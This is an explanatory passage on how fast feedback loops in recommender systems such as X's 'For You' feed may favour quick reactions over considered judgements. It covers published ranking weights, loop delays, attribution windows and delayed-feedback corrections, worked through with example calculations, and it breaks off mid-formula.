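# Fast feedback loops in recommender systems and the advantage they give to quick reactions

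## How reactions decide what people see next

A recommender system is software that picks items from a large collection and ranks them for one person. Such systems choose the posts in a Facebook or X feed, the next video on TikTok and the films that Netflix suggests. The software learns what each person is likely to enjoy from what people tap, watch, reply to and scroll past. It uses these reactions to choose what to show next, which leads to new reactions, and this cycle is called a feedback loop.

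Critics of social media often argue that a short feedback loop favours posts that provoke an immediate response over posts that people value on reflection. The usual example is the hot take, a hastily formed, provocative opinion. This criticism combines several claims, some with much better evidence than others. Following a single post through the loop makes them easier to separate.

### One turn of the loop

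Suppose someone posts one sentence on X saying that cities should ban bicycles from main roads. A few minutes later, a user who does not follow the author opens the app. X (2026) describes what happens next in its documentation for the "For You" feed, the default timeline.

The system first gathers candidates by pulling recent posts from accounts the viewer follows and searching the rest of the platform for posts that fit the viewer's interests. The search turns the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and takes the posts whose lists best match the viewer's. Filters then remove posts that the viewer has already seen, that contain muted words or that are past an age limit. The search finds the bicycle post because this viewer has lately been replying to posts about traffic. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading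 of X's code, reports a pool of a few thousand posts, of which 35 reach the feed.

Next comes the ranker, the part of the system that scores candidates and puts them in order for one user. X's ranker is a neural network that estimates a separate probability for each thing the viewer might do: like the post, reply, repost it, linger on it, mute the author, report it and so on. A simple sum combines them:

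score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes and replies carry positive weights, while mutes and reports carry negative ones. X released the weights in August 2026, Slashdot reported. The weighted sum is based on what one viewer will probably do, not on how many people have already liked the post.

The system makes some adjustments, such as lowering the score of the fifth post in a row from one author, and then shows the highest-scoring posts. The viewer sees the bicycle post near the top and types an angry reply within seconds.

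That reply now affects later feeds in two ways. First, it joins the viewer's history, which the ranker uses as an input at a later request. The same model then gives higher scores to more posts about bicycles, without any retraining. Second, the reply can become training data. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes this process in a recommender that ByteDance, the company that built TikTok, runs for its customers. The software pairs each reaction with what the system knew about the user and the item at the time, and uses the pair to adjust the model's parameters, the stored numbers that turn inputs into predictions. Training can therefore carry one person's reaction into other people's feeds. A stranger who likes arguments about traffic may get the bicycle post because this viewer replied to it.

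Other platforms build their feeds much as X does. A Knight First Amendment Institute paper comparing five platforms finds that all of them select candidates, rank them, and then assemble the feed. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) describes a similar process and lists predicted reactions that include likes, shares, and screenshots.

### What a reaction is evidence of

Engagement means recorded behaviour such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains why nearly every large platform does this. A company may want advertising revenue, or users who are glad they came, but it has no good way to connect either goal to the choice of one post at one moment, whereas engagement gives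 feedback on every post. TikTok gets this feedback even from people who never press a button, because its app shows one video at a time and the user has to swipe to leave it.

A platform that treats engagement as a guide to what people want assumes that their behavior shows their preferences, which economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that most models of users rely on this assumption, and that it would mislead even a platform that ignored profit and only wanted to make people happy. Although clickbait also gets views, the assumption often works. On a poster for the same paper, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the one with the most views might simply be the best.

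A system can instead ask people what they want, and what they say is called a stated preference. Both answers and behaviour can be hasty or thoughtful. For example, a user can tap "not interested" on a survey without reading the question, or come back a week later to finish a long article. Two more terms therefore describe how much thought went into a response, whether it was an answer or an action. A quick reaction is a response made within seconds and with little deliberation. A considered judgement is what a person says or chooses about a post after time to think.

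Researchers can collect considered judgements, but nobody has ever observed a "considered preference". *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) uses that term for the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control.

The last basic term is amplification, which is how much more exposure a ranker gives a post than a stated baseline would. If the bicycle post gets 10,000 views from the ranker and would have got 2,000 from a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no predicted engagement), the ranker has amplified it fivefold. The factor would be different if the baseline were a random draw from the whole platform. AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* points out that every recommendation algorithm amplifies some speech and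 suppresses other speech, so a criticism of amplification has to concern which posts gain. For example, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that among 715 X users who filled in a survey of their values, posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts in line with them.

### Two speeds

"Fast" can refer to two delays. The first is the time between a person seeing a post and reacting to it. The second, loop delay, is the time from that reaction until it changes what the platform shows someone.

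How quickly people react and how quickly a platform uses their reactions can vary independently. A viewer may like a post after one second, while the platform does nothing with the like until it retrains overnight. Another viewer may think for a week before buying a book that a post recommended, and the platform may act on the purchase within a minute. Evidence that people react hastily online therefore doesn't by itself show whether a platform should update its ranker every hour or every day. Viewers can also get angry at a television as quickly as at a phone, though older media adjust more slowly. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) note in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* that newspapers and cable news also have feedback loops, as editors adjust their coverage to chase ratings, but over longer periods.

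Loop delay consists of several delays. On X, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a user who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed based on scores the system has already computed, so a new reply may not affect the feed for that long. Training adds its own delays, and *WeiPS* (2020), which describes software for continuously updated recommenders, names two. The system has to wait for a set period, called the attribution window, before it records that a user didn't react. Then it has to copy the new parameters to the machines that serve users. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) calculates that copying a whole 200-terabyte model over a commodity network takes more than four hours.

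ByteDance's engineers got around this by copying only the parameters that had changed. They send out the parameters for individual users and items every few minutes, so a reply can affect part of the model almost at once. They update the shared neural network once a day. A system with a short loop delay can still use old behavior. Meta's inputs include the number of recommended posts a user viewed in the last day and the list of posts the user shared in the last 180 days.

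Frequent updates help because interests shift and a stale model predicts worse. Liu and colleagues trained a model on five days of advertising clicks, then updated it with data from the next two days about every five hours, every hour or every half hour. They measured how often the model scored a clicked ad above an unclicked one. The results were 79.66, 79.78 and 79.80 per cent respectively, against about 79.4 per cent for a model without the updates. Most of the gain from faster updating came from the move to hourly updates. A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models showed a much larger advantage for continuous training over periodic training, between 14 and 18 per cent on each of seven days. Small differences also matter commercially. The 2025 paper on model freshness puts the accuracy loss that revenue-critical systems tolerate at 0.01 per cent, and cites industry studies in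 which a five-minute delay did measurable damage.

All of these figures are about predicting behaviour. ByteDance's engineers did not ask whether people were happier with what they saw when the model updated faster, and click predictions could improve whether or not they were.

### Four links

Stray and colleagues recommend splitting any supposed feedback loop into causal links and testing each one separately. Applied to the claim about quick reactions, that gives four:

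1. Quick reactions differ from considered judgements. To test this, collect both from the same people about the same posts.
2. Rankers learn mainly from quick reactions. This calls for a look inside the system, at what the ranker predicts, how much data of each kind it gets and how it weighs them.
3. Exposure then shifts towards posts that provoke quick reactions. Here the test is to compare a live feed with a baseline.
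4. A shorter loop delay strengthens the shift. The direct test is to run the same ranker with different delays and compare the feeds.

Only the fourth claim is about how quickly the platform updates its ranker. The first three could all be true of a ranker retrained once a year. If they are true and the fourth is false, slowing the updates will do nothing to fix a feed, but changing which reactions the ranker counts might still help a lot.

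Stray and colleagues describe a different loop, in which engagement changes what the recommender shows, which changes what people believe, which changes engagement. They judge that each of these links probably exists in some form, though the effects may be small and depend on context, and they ask what the problem would be if nobody's mind changed. The advantage given to quick reactions would still be a problem in that case, because a feed full of posts that people would rather have skipped is a worse feed even if no reader's opinions change.

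A case from Facebook offers suggestive evidence for the first three links. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe an audit that two of them carried out with other researchers. Facebook's News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the auditors allowed for how interested the user was in the content. Yet users told the auditors that they valued both groups' posts equally. Few people may be willing to tell a researcher that they prefer friends of their own race, but two other results don't depend on honest survey answers. The auditors did not find the pattern in "People You May Know", Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where users choose more deliberately, and in a laboratory version time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The two Facebook tools differ in other ways besides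 how quickly users choose, so the comparison is not proof.

The same paper gives a reason to expect the second link to hold. People do quick things more often, so the more automatic signals probably arrive in greater volume. A platform can offset this by giving rarer actions larger weights. The type of action is also an unreliable measure of how quickly someone reacted. Kleinberg and his co-authors class commenting as more deliberate than clicking, which is fair on average but doesn't hold for the angry reply to the bicycle post.

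The fourth link is the hardest to judge by reasoning alone. In its favour, a ranker that updates within minutes can act on quick replies from a post's first viewers, and spread the post further, before anyone has had time to form a considered judgement of it. Against it, people also hide and mute posts within seconds, so a fast loop can bury a bad post sooner. Loops also level off, as Stray and colleagues stress, because platforms deliberately mix their feeds and people have limited time. If a fast loop and a slow one level off at the same point, the fast one only gets the feed there earlier. That may still matter when a post circulates for only a day or two.

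### Quick and slow without two minds

Writers on this subject often distinguish "system 1" thinking, which is fast, automatic and impulsive, from "system 2" thinking, which is slow and reflective. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made these terms from psychology famous, and they make it easy to describe rankers as favoring system 1 at the expense of system 2.

Psychologists disagree about whether people have two systems of thinking. The theory requires fast processes to also be unintended, effortless and outside awareness. John Bargh argued in 1994 that intention, awareness, efficiency and control are separate issues, and in 2018 he and David Melnikoff called the division into two types a myth. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who defend a version of the division, concede that speed is only a typical feature of the first type, and they define the second by its need for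 working memory. On either view, knowing that a reply took two seconds is not enough to tell which kind of process produced it.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge in *The Inversion Problem* that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes by a wide margin, when the environment is predictable and people have had practice. An experienced user who recognises spam in half a second gains nothing by thinking about it longer. Deliberate answers can also be misleading, because people tell surveys what makes them look good or what they wish were true of them. Someone who asks for more documentaries may never watch one.

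People who build formal models of feeds have mostly avoided the dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose 2022 model likens scrolling to eating potato chips, say they chose the labels "system 1" and "system 2" "for evocativeness" and do not rely on the psychology. In their model, system 1 carries the user on to the next item, and system 2 decides whether to leave only when system 1 has lost interest. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) assigns the roles differently. In its example of a person who wants calm music while working, system 2 picks the first track and system 1 determines how long autoplay runs. The roles can differ because both models require only a conflict between what keeps a person engaged and what benefits that person.

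Ranking posts by predicted replies can favor those that people value less, whatever prompts the replies. Suppose 100 people each see two posts. One, about bicycles, draws 8 quick replies, and the next day 20 of the 100 say it was worth their time. The other, explaining how the city plans its junctions, draws 2 replies, and 60 people say it was worth their time. A ranker that orders posts by predicted replies will put the bicycle post first, whether the replies came from a separate mental system, boredom or a sincere interest in bicycles. This order differs from a ranking by considered value because the relationship between replies and value varies from post to post. If replies always rose and fell with considered value, ranking by either would give the same order, even if people replied without thinking.

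Which order a platform ought to prefer is a separate question. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan choose to treat people's reflective preferences as their actual ones. Someone who distrusts surveys more than clicks could accept all four links and still make the opposite choice.

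## Tracing a platform's signals and delays

To find out whether a platform learns mainly from quick reactions, a researcher can list every reaction it records, along with each reaction's weight in the ranker, how long people take to produce it, and how long the platform takes to act on it. Most companies keep their weights secret, so the weight column usually stays blank. X published its weights in August 2026, so its "For You" feed is a good case for trying the method.

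### The weights X published

Twitter, as X was then called, released a ranking formula in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that platforms often change the weights in such formulas and noted that Twitter had already updated the file once. X later built a new system and released code for it in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers object that the code gave little help to anyone trying to understand how X works. A version from May still lacked the settings, which X added on 13 August along with the code it uses to train and run the ranker.

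The table below lists the main signals roughly from fastest to slowest. The weights come from X's parameter file, as reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") by Antipov (2026) and *X published the real rules of reach* by the marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026). The two lists agree, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* matches them where it gives numbers. The times are rough estimates of how people use the app, not measurements.

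| Signal | Weight, August 2026 | Time people usually take |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the post | 0.004 per second | None beyond the viewing itself |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 | Seconds |
| Like | 0.5 | Seconds |
| Repost | 1 | Seconds |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | Seconds |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | Seconds |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | Seconds |
| Report | −234 | Under a minute |
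| Reply | 5 | Seconds if angry, minutes if careful |
| Quoting the post with a comment | 5 | Seconds to minutes |
| Sending it by direct message | 5 | Seconds to minutes |
| Copying the link | 20 | Often after reading to the end |
| Following the author | 4 | Often after a look at the profile |
| Survey answer | None listed | Minutes to days |
| Return visit next week | None listed | Days |

Every weighted signal can reach X within a few minutes of the viewer seeing the post. The two slowest signals have no weight in any of these lists, although X sometimes puts a survey in the twelfth slot of the feed. So the list supports the claim that rankers learn mainly from quick reactions, at least for X.

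The weights complicate this, because they tend to rise with effort. Copying a link and sending it to someone takes more thought than tapping a heart, and it counts 40 times as much. But effort isn't the only reason, because according to a comment in X's file, each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often it happens. A rare action therefore needs a large weight to have any effect. Nobody outside X can tell how much of the weight of 20 for copying a link reflects how much X values it and how much offsets its rarity.

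The ranker also gives the same weight to a predicted reply whether it is angry or careful. To distinguish them, X would need to predict angry and careful replies separately instead of making one prediction for all replies.

The weights change between releases, so anyone using these numbers should check the file again first. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, compares successive releases and finds that by about the end of November the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. Relative to a like, the "not interested" penalty has shrunk since August, from about 86 times the weight to about 79, although Mick presents the change as a harsher penalty. The weight of a click on a post fell from 0.4 to 0.274.

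### Scoring two posts

The table below shows what the ranker might predict for one viewer of the post about banning bicycles and the post explaining how a city plans its junctions. The probabilities are invented, and any action not listed has a probability of zero.

| Action and weight | Junction explainer | Bicycle hot take |
|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.030 | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.020 |
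| Reply (5) | 0.005 × 5 = 0.025 | 0.04 × 5 = 0.200 |
| Copied link (20) | 0.002 × 20 = 0.040 | 0 |
| "Not interested" (−43.2) | 0 | 0.001 × −43.2 = −0.043 |
| Report (−234) | 0 | 0.0002 × −234 = −0.047 |
| Score | 0.095 | 0.130 |

The hot take ranks first, even though the viewer is more likely to like the explainer and might share it. Replies account for all of the hot take's lead. If the chance of a reply to it fell from 4 per cent to below 3.3 per cent, the explainer would rank first.

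The result is just as sensitive to reports. Doubling the chance of a report, from 2 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, cuts the hot take's score to about 0.083 and puts it second. The two posts tie when that chance is about 3.5 in 10,000. A ranker therefore has to estimate very small probabilities well, because a modest error can change which post the viewer sees first.

X's other rules can widen or narrow the gap between the two scores. If the viewer and the author follow each other, an original post gets a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. If that applies to both posts, the explainer's score rises to 0.17 and the hot take's to 0.73, so the hot take goes from scoring about a third higher to scoring more than four times as high. The bonus is presumably meant to get friends talking to each other, but it rewards their arguments equally. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't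 follow by 0.75. If the viewer followed only the explainer's author, the two posts would nearly tie, with 0.098 for the hot take and 0.095 for the explainer.

Viewing time could reverse the order. At 0.004 per second, the explainer needs about nine more seconds of predicted viewing than the hot take to catch up. If the viewer would spend 30 seconds on the explainer and 5 on the hot take, the explainer scores 0.215 and the hot take 0.150. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions against treating this sort of sum as a real exchange rate, because the model may rescale its predictions of viewing time. Still, viewing time is the fastest signal on the list, and here it helps the post that takes more thought, so quick signals don't always favour hot takes, even within one formula.

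If the later weights that Mick reports were used and the others left unchanged, the explainer would score 0.107 and the hot take 0.126, before counting any viewing time. X has also changed how it treats predicted replies since August. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, says in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* that the algorithm no longer favours them. A company can change its weights whenever it likes, as Facebook did with its emoji reactions.

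### Why weights multiply probabilities

Soon after the August release, people on X divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov reports that X's developers added a note to the code on 14 August to correct this, since the weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of reports and likes.

The distinction matters because some actions are much rarer than others. According to the note, the average chance of a report is less than a thousandth of the average chance of a like. Since the report weight is 468 times the size of the like weight, the average report term subtracts less than 468/1,000, or 0.47, of what the average like term adds. With a weight of −1, reports would hardly affect the ranking.

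The invented hot take ranked first even though its chance of a report is only 200 times lower than its chance of a like. That makes its ratio of reports to likes at least five times that of the average post on X.

A formula built on counts would instead give every viewer the same score for a post, and it would favour old posts, which have had longer to collect likes. It would also be easier to attack, because a few hundred people could agree to report a post and lower its ranking for everyone. X's developers say that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and that the ranker learns from it only when the person saw the post in the home feed. So people who follow a link from a group chat to report a post should have little effect on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that coordinated reports could still influence moderation or other systems outside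 the formula.

Engagement counts do matter elsewhere on X. The May release notes in xAI's public repository, *x-algorithm*, mention a component that attaches them to candidate posts. The August code can also lift a post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in someone's feed if the post is less than a day old and has fewer than 1,000 views, and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. By late November, Mick reports, this boost covered authors with up to 50,000 followers, lasted for a post's first two hours or 200 views, and used early likes to choose which posts to try.

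That push is probably the clearest advantage X's code gives to quick reactions. A reader who thinks about a post over dinner and likes it afterwards may be too late to affect the push.

### What X left out

The August release lets an outsider check the sum, but not the predictions that go into it. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists the gaps. X published the design of its neural network without the trained parameters. It also withheld the search index that finds posts outside the viewer's network, the prompts for the AI system that checks posts, some of its safety rules, and the auction that selects advertisements. Several thresholds for violation severity appear only as a placeholder, 9.99.

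X supplied artificial data and a smaller version of the model, so researchers can run the code. They still can't enter a real post and a real user to see what X would predict. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, says the company published the code so that people could audit and criticise it. Outsiders can now criticise the weights in detail, but they have to look at real feeds to learn whether hot takes get higher scores.

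X's published code shows that the ranker uses each user's history of actions, but X left out the code that builds this history. That omission matters especially for loop delay, because readers can't tell whether an angry reply enters the history after one second or ten minutes.

Antipov reports a filter that removes posts more than 48 hours old, and Mick describes the same limit in the later release. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* argues that calling this a universal cut-off overstates it, because the age limit depends on where a candidate came from. Where the limit applies, slow signals arrive too late to help the post itself. If someone decides on Thursday that a post from Monday was excellent, that judgement can only affect which later posts the system selects.

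### How long a reaction takes to act

A reaction affects later feeds faster through the viewer's own history than through training, because the system only has to store the reaction and read it at the next request. On X, the visible part of that delay is the three-minute cache. Training takes more steps, which engineers at two Chinese companies have described in enough detail to follow.

In ByteDance's Monolith, a program called a joiner uses an identifier to match each user action with the record of the recommendation that led to it. Someone may see a product on Monday and not buy it until Thursday, so the joiner keeps recent records in memory and moves older ones to disk, where it can still find them.

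After training, Monolith sends the serving machines only the parameters that have changed, which keeps each update small. In Liu and colleagues' example, the parameters for 100,000 users and items change in a minute, with 1,024 numbers stored for each. At four bytes per number, the update is about 400 megabytes, which is easy to move within a data centre.

The Monolith paper covers a service for ByteDance's business customers, though people often cite it as a description of TikTok's algorithm. It doesn't establish how TikTok trained its main feed, either at the time or since.

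*TWIN* (Chang et al., 2023) describes a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, that searches as many as 100,000 of a user's past actions for the 100 or so most relevant to a candidate video, then uses those to predict whether the user will click. New user logs reached the training system in under 8 minutes, and updated parameters went to the serving machines every 5 minutes. A reaction at noon could therefore alter strangers' rankings by about 12:13. Kuaishou combined this short delay with a long record of each user's actions, so a fast loop can still use what people did months ago.

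Both papers are too old to show what ByteDance or Kuaishou does today. More recent work tries to remove the copying step. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems* (2025) proposes training small corrections to the model on the serving machines, which often have spare processing power. This improved accuracy by 0.04 to 0.24 per cent compared with sending over the changed parameters.

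A platform can use a slow signal in ranking before it arrives, by predicting it. Once a model has learned which posts people tend to copy links to, it can predict a copied link for a new post that nobody has seen. A platform could do the same with survey answers or return visits. It would have to wait for them during training, but when ranking posts it could predict them as quickly as it predicts likes. Slow arrival is mostly a problem when a post differs from everything before it, because the earliest evidence about that post will be quick reactions.

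### Why companies pay for short delays

Advertising gives the clearest reason to update a model quickly. A platform that charges for clicks wants to show the ad with the highest expected revenue, which is roughly the price per click multiplied by the chance of a click. Suppose one advertiser pays $1.00 per click and 1 per cent of viewers click, while another pays $0.50 and 3 per cent click. A thousand views earn $10 from the first ad and $15 from the second. If the second ad became popular this morning and the model still estimates its click rate at 1.5 per cent, the platform values it at $7.50, shows the first ad instead, and earns $5 less per thousand views than it could have.

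*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) measured the effect of stale models and found that retraining daily instead of weekly reduced prediction error by about 1 per cent. For a large ad business, that improvement is worth a lot of money, and the engineering it requires may cost much less.

Feeds have a similar incentive because posts don't last long. Suppose a ranker learns about each post separately and updates once a day. A post published at a random time waits 12 hours on average for the next update, which is a quarter of its life if the feed drops it after 48 hours. Hourly updates reduce the average wait to half an hour. A ranker that doesn't learn until the next day is nearly useless for breaking news or a football match, and both users and advertisers would notice.

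A company could adopt a short loop delay for ad revenue and fresh news, and favour quick reactions as a side effect, even if nobody wanted more hot takes.

### Reactions that arrive too late

When a user does nothing, the data looks the same whether they will never react or just haven't yet. If they react after the attribution window has closed, the training data wrongly records no reaction.

He and colleagues describe the trade-off in choosing the window. A long one delays training and fills up memory with records waiting for an answer, while a short one loses real clicks. The losses also fall unevenly. For a given type of reaction,

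recorded rate = true rate × share of reactions that arrive within the window

Suppose 6 per cent of viewers eventually share each of the two posts about traffic. Nearly everyone who shares the hot take does so within a minute, but only a third of those who share the explainer do so within an hour, because the others read it first or save it for the evening. If the system counts only shares made within an hour, it records a share rate of 6 per cent for the hot take and 2 per cent for the explainer. A ranker trained on those records will predict three times as many shares for posts like the hot take, although viewers eventually share both posts at the same rate.

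This bias comes entirely from not waiting long enough, and it can arise without any difference in weights or preference for anger. A platform that wants fresher training data has a reason to shorten the window, so this is one specific way a short loop delay could favour quick reactions.

*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR Prediction* (2019), by Ktena and colleagues at Twitter, describes a way to train video ad models immediately and still use late clicks. The system records a "no" as soon as someone sees an ad and adds a separate "yes" if the person clicks later, so each click produces both a false "no" and a correct "yes". If the true click rate is p, then 100 views produce 100 "no" records and 100p "yes" records, and the share of "yes" records is p/(1 + p). The engineers can recover the true rate from a recorded share b by calculating b/(1 −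 b). For example, a true rate of 20 per cent appears as 16.7 per cent, which the formula converts back to 20.

That correction works once the late clicks have come in. Until then, the records for anything people react to slowly still contain too many false negatives.

Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014) is the standard treatment of the problem. Chapelle worked at Criteo, an advertising company that wanted to predict which ad clicks would lead to a purchase or another action the advertiser cared about. About half of these actions came more than a day after the click, and 13 per cent came more than two weeks after it. Waiting for all of them would have left the prediction model weeks out of date.

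Chapelle's solution is to estimate two things together, namely whether a person will ever react and how long the reaction will take. Let p be the chance of an eventual reaction. The model assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the average delay is 1/λ. If a time e has passed, the chance of having seen no reaction so far is

(1 − p) + p × exp(−λe)

The first part covers people who will never react, and the second covers people who will react but haven't yet. Both p and λ depend on the user and the item, so the model can learn that some reactions take longer than others.

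For example, suppose 10 per cent of viewers will eventually share a long article, after an average delay of two days. The chance that a viewer hasn't shared it after one day is 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−0.5), or about 0.961, of which 0.061 comes from viewers who will share it later. A viewer who hasn't shared it by then therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of doing so later, and the model gives the silence less weight than a definite "no". If the average delay were one minute, a day of silence would almost certainly mean the viewer was never going to share it.

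A platform can use this method to keep its loop short and remove much of the bias against slow reactions. It has to estimate the delays roughly correctly, and an exponential curve may fit badly when people react either at once or the following evening. It also needs data that goes back far enough to include the late reactions. The correction can only recover reactions that the platform eventually records, so it misses someone who realises a week later that a post changed how they think about traffic but never taps anything.

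## Calculating when a fast loop favours quick reactions

A platform that counts reactions too early will underrate any post that people are slow to react to. A small calculation with made-up numbers shows when a count is too early.

Suppose a platform shows each of two new posts to 1,000 people at the same moment. Post A gets 50 reactions, all within a minute. Post B gets 80, but with a half-life of two hours, so half of them have arrived after two hours and three quarters after four. After w hours, the number of reactions to post B is

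80 × (1 − 2^(−w/2))

The platform counts the reactions so far and divides the next 1,000 showings between the posts in proportion.

| Time of the count | Reactions to A | Reactions to B | A's share of the next 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50 | 4.5 | 918 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 23.4 | 681 |
| 2 hours | 50 | 40 | 556 |
| 2.8 hours | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| 6 hours | 50 | 70 | 417 |
| 24 hours | 50 | 80 | 385 |

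More people eventually react to B, but a platform that counts reactions after ten minutes shows A eleven times as often as B. Ten minutes is realistic, since Monolith sends out some of its changed parameters every few minutes. The posts have equal counts at about 2.8 hours, and any later count favours B.

The general formula for the break-even time is

half-life of B × log₂(B's total ÷ (B's total − A's total))

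which here is 2 × log₂(80/30). If the half-life were ten minutes instead of two hours, the platform would only have to wait 14 minutes. The wait gets longer as the totals get closer. With 55 eventual reactions to B, break-even comes at about 6.9 hours, and with 50 or fewer B never gets ahead. A loop delay is therefore only short or long relative to the time people need to react to the posts in question.

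### What happens after the first count

Whether B recovers depends on whether the platform ranks by total reactions or by reactions per showing. Suppose the platform counts at ten minutes, gives A 918 of the next 1,000 showings and B the other 82, and then waits until every reaction has come in. A has now had 1,918 showings and about 96 reactions, while B has had 1,082 showings and about 87 reactions. If the platform ranks by total reactions, A stays ahead even with complete data, because its early lead got it more showings. Ranking by reactions per showing corrects the error, putting B ahead with 8 per cent to A's 5 per cent. X's ranker estimates a probability for each viewer, which is closer to ranking by reactions per showing.

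A's share also depends on whether the platform keeps updating the split as reactions arrive. Suppose viewers arrive at a steady rate for 48 hours, and the platform continually redivides the showings using the latest reactions from the first 1,000 people who saw each post. A then gets 55 per cent of the showings in the first six hours, but only 41 per cent over the whole 48. If the platform instead split the showings evenly for six hours and then began using the counts, A would get 40 per cent over the 48 hours. If it knew the final totals from the start, A would get 38 per cent.

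So B loses very little from frequent updating in this example, as long as late reactions still count when they arrive. B loses much more when a short attribution window counts reactions once, early, and never adds the later ones. A platform can have either problem without the other, since it could update every minute with a one-week window or once a day with a ten-minute window.

The early hours would matter more if most people saw a post within six hours of its publication, in which case the 55 per cent is the relevant figure. They could also matter more because real feeds don't share showings in proportion to reactions. If the platform always showed whichever post had more reactions, A would get every showing for the first 2.8 hours and none after that. A would then get 6 per cent of the showings if posts last 48 hours, but 47 per cent if they last six hours.

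A ranker can do better by predicting late reactions. If about 5.6 per cent of B's reactions arrive in the first ten minutes, dividing the early count by 0.056 recovers the total of 80 on average. Chapelle's correction for late purchases uses the same idea. This removes A's systematic advantage, but the estimate is noisy because few reactions have arrived. By chance B might have two reactions after ten minutes, which scales up to 36, or seven, which scales up to 125. Waiting an hour makes the estimate much steadier.

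The calculation also doesn't show what the reactions mean. B's 80 might come from people who read the post carefully or from people who were in the mood for an argument after work.

### Late purchases in advertising data

The two posts are like slot machines in a bandit problem, where a gambler has to find out which of several machines pays best by playing them. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) covers the case where results arrive late and the delay depends on the result. While a large enough share of the results is outstanding, the best machine can look worse than an inferior one.

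Most measurements of the effect come from advertising, where a purchase can follow a click by days. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) uses a standard Criteo dataset of about 16 million ad clicks, which records purchases and similar actions for up to 30 days. Complete records would hold about 0.53 nats of information per click on whether the person went on to buy (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit). Waiting 12 hours after each click gave 0.24 nats, less than half of that total, while waiting 30 days gave 0.52.

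The loss of accuracy was much smaller. A model trained on short-window records scored only about two points below one trained on the eventual outcomes, on a 100-point measure of how reliably a model ranks buyers above non-buyers. This may be because early buyers are much like late buyers, so a model can learn about both from the early ones. Posts A and B are a worse case because the delay differs between them.

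*Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) reports a result closer to that case. The paper divides the purchases in the Criteo test data into five equal groups by delay, then compares an ordinary model, trained on incomplete records, with an "oracle" trained on the true outcomes. The ordinary model did better than the oracle on the quickest fifth of purchases. The paper tentatively attributes this to quick purchases making up too large a share of the positive examples in incomplete records. If that is right, the ordinary model had specialised in quick buyers, much as a ranker with a short window would specialise in posts like A.

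Engineers have several ways to reduce the advantage of quick reactions without slowing the whole loop. Ktena and colleagues trained ad models on two days of Twitter data, tested them on the next four hours, and found that correcting for late clicks could work better than the simpler method of waiting a fixed number of hours for them. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (2026) describes a system that trains one model on immediate actions and another on anything a viewer does on the recommended channel over the following days. The first keeps the ranking current, and the second counts a viewer who ignores a stream on Monday but returns to the channel on Wednesday.

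This research has mostly concerned a narrow kind of slow reaction. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) reports that almost all of it predicts whether a click leads to a purchase, and claims to be the first study to predict how much money the purchases bring in. Neither prediction covers whether the buyer was glad of the purchase a month later.

### Longer sessions that people enjoy less

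Even a platform that waits for every reaction can misread what the reactions mean. Kleinberg and colleagues show how in their potato-chip model of scrolling, which has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the user, on reflection.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing during that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more.
- p is the chance, after each item, that impulse carries the user on to the next one regardless.

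A session has two phases. In the first, the user still wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W, its value minus the value of the time it took. Then the user has had enough, but impulse may keep the session going. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W, because the time is gone and the item gives nothing back. Adding the two phases gives

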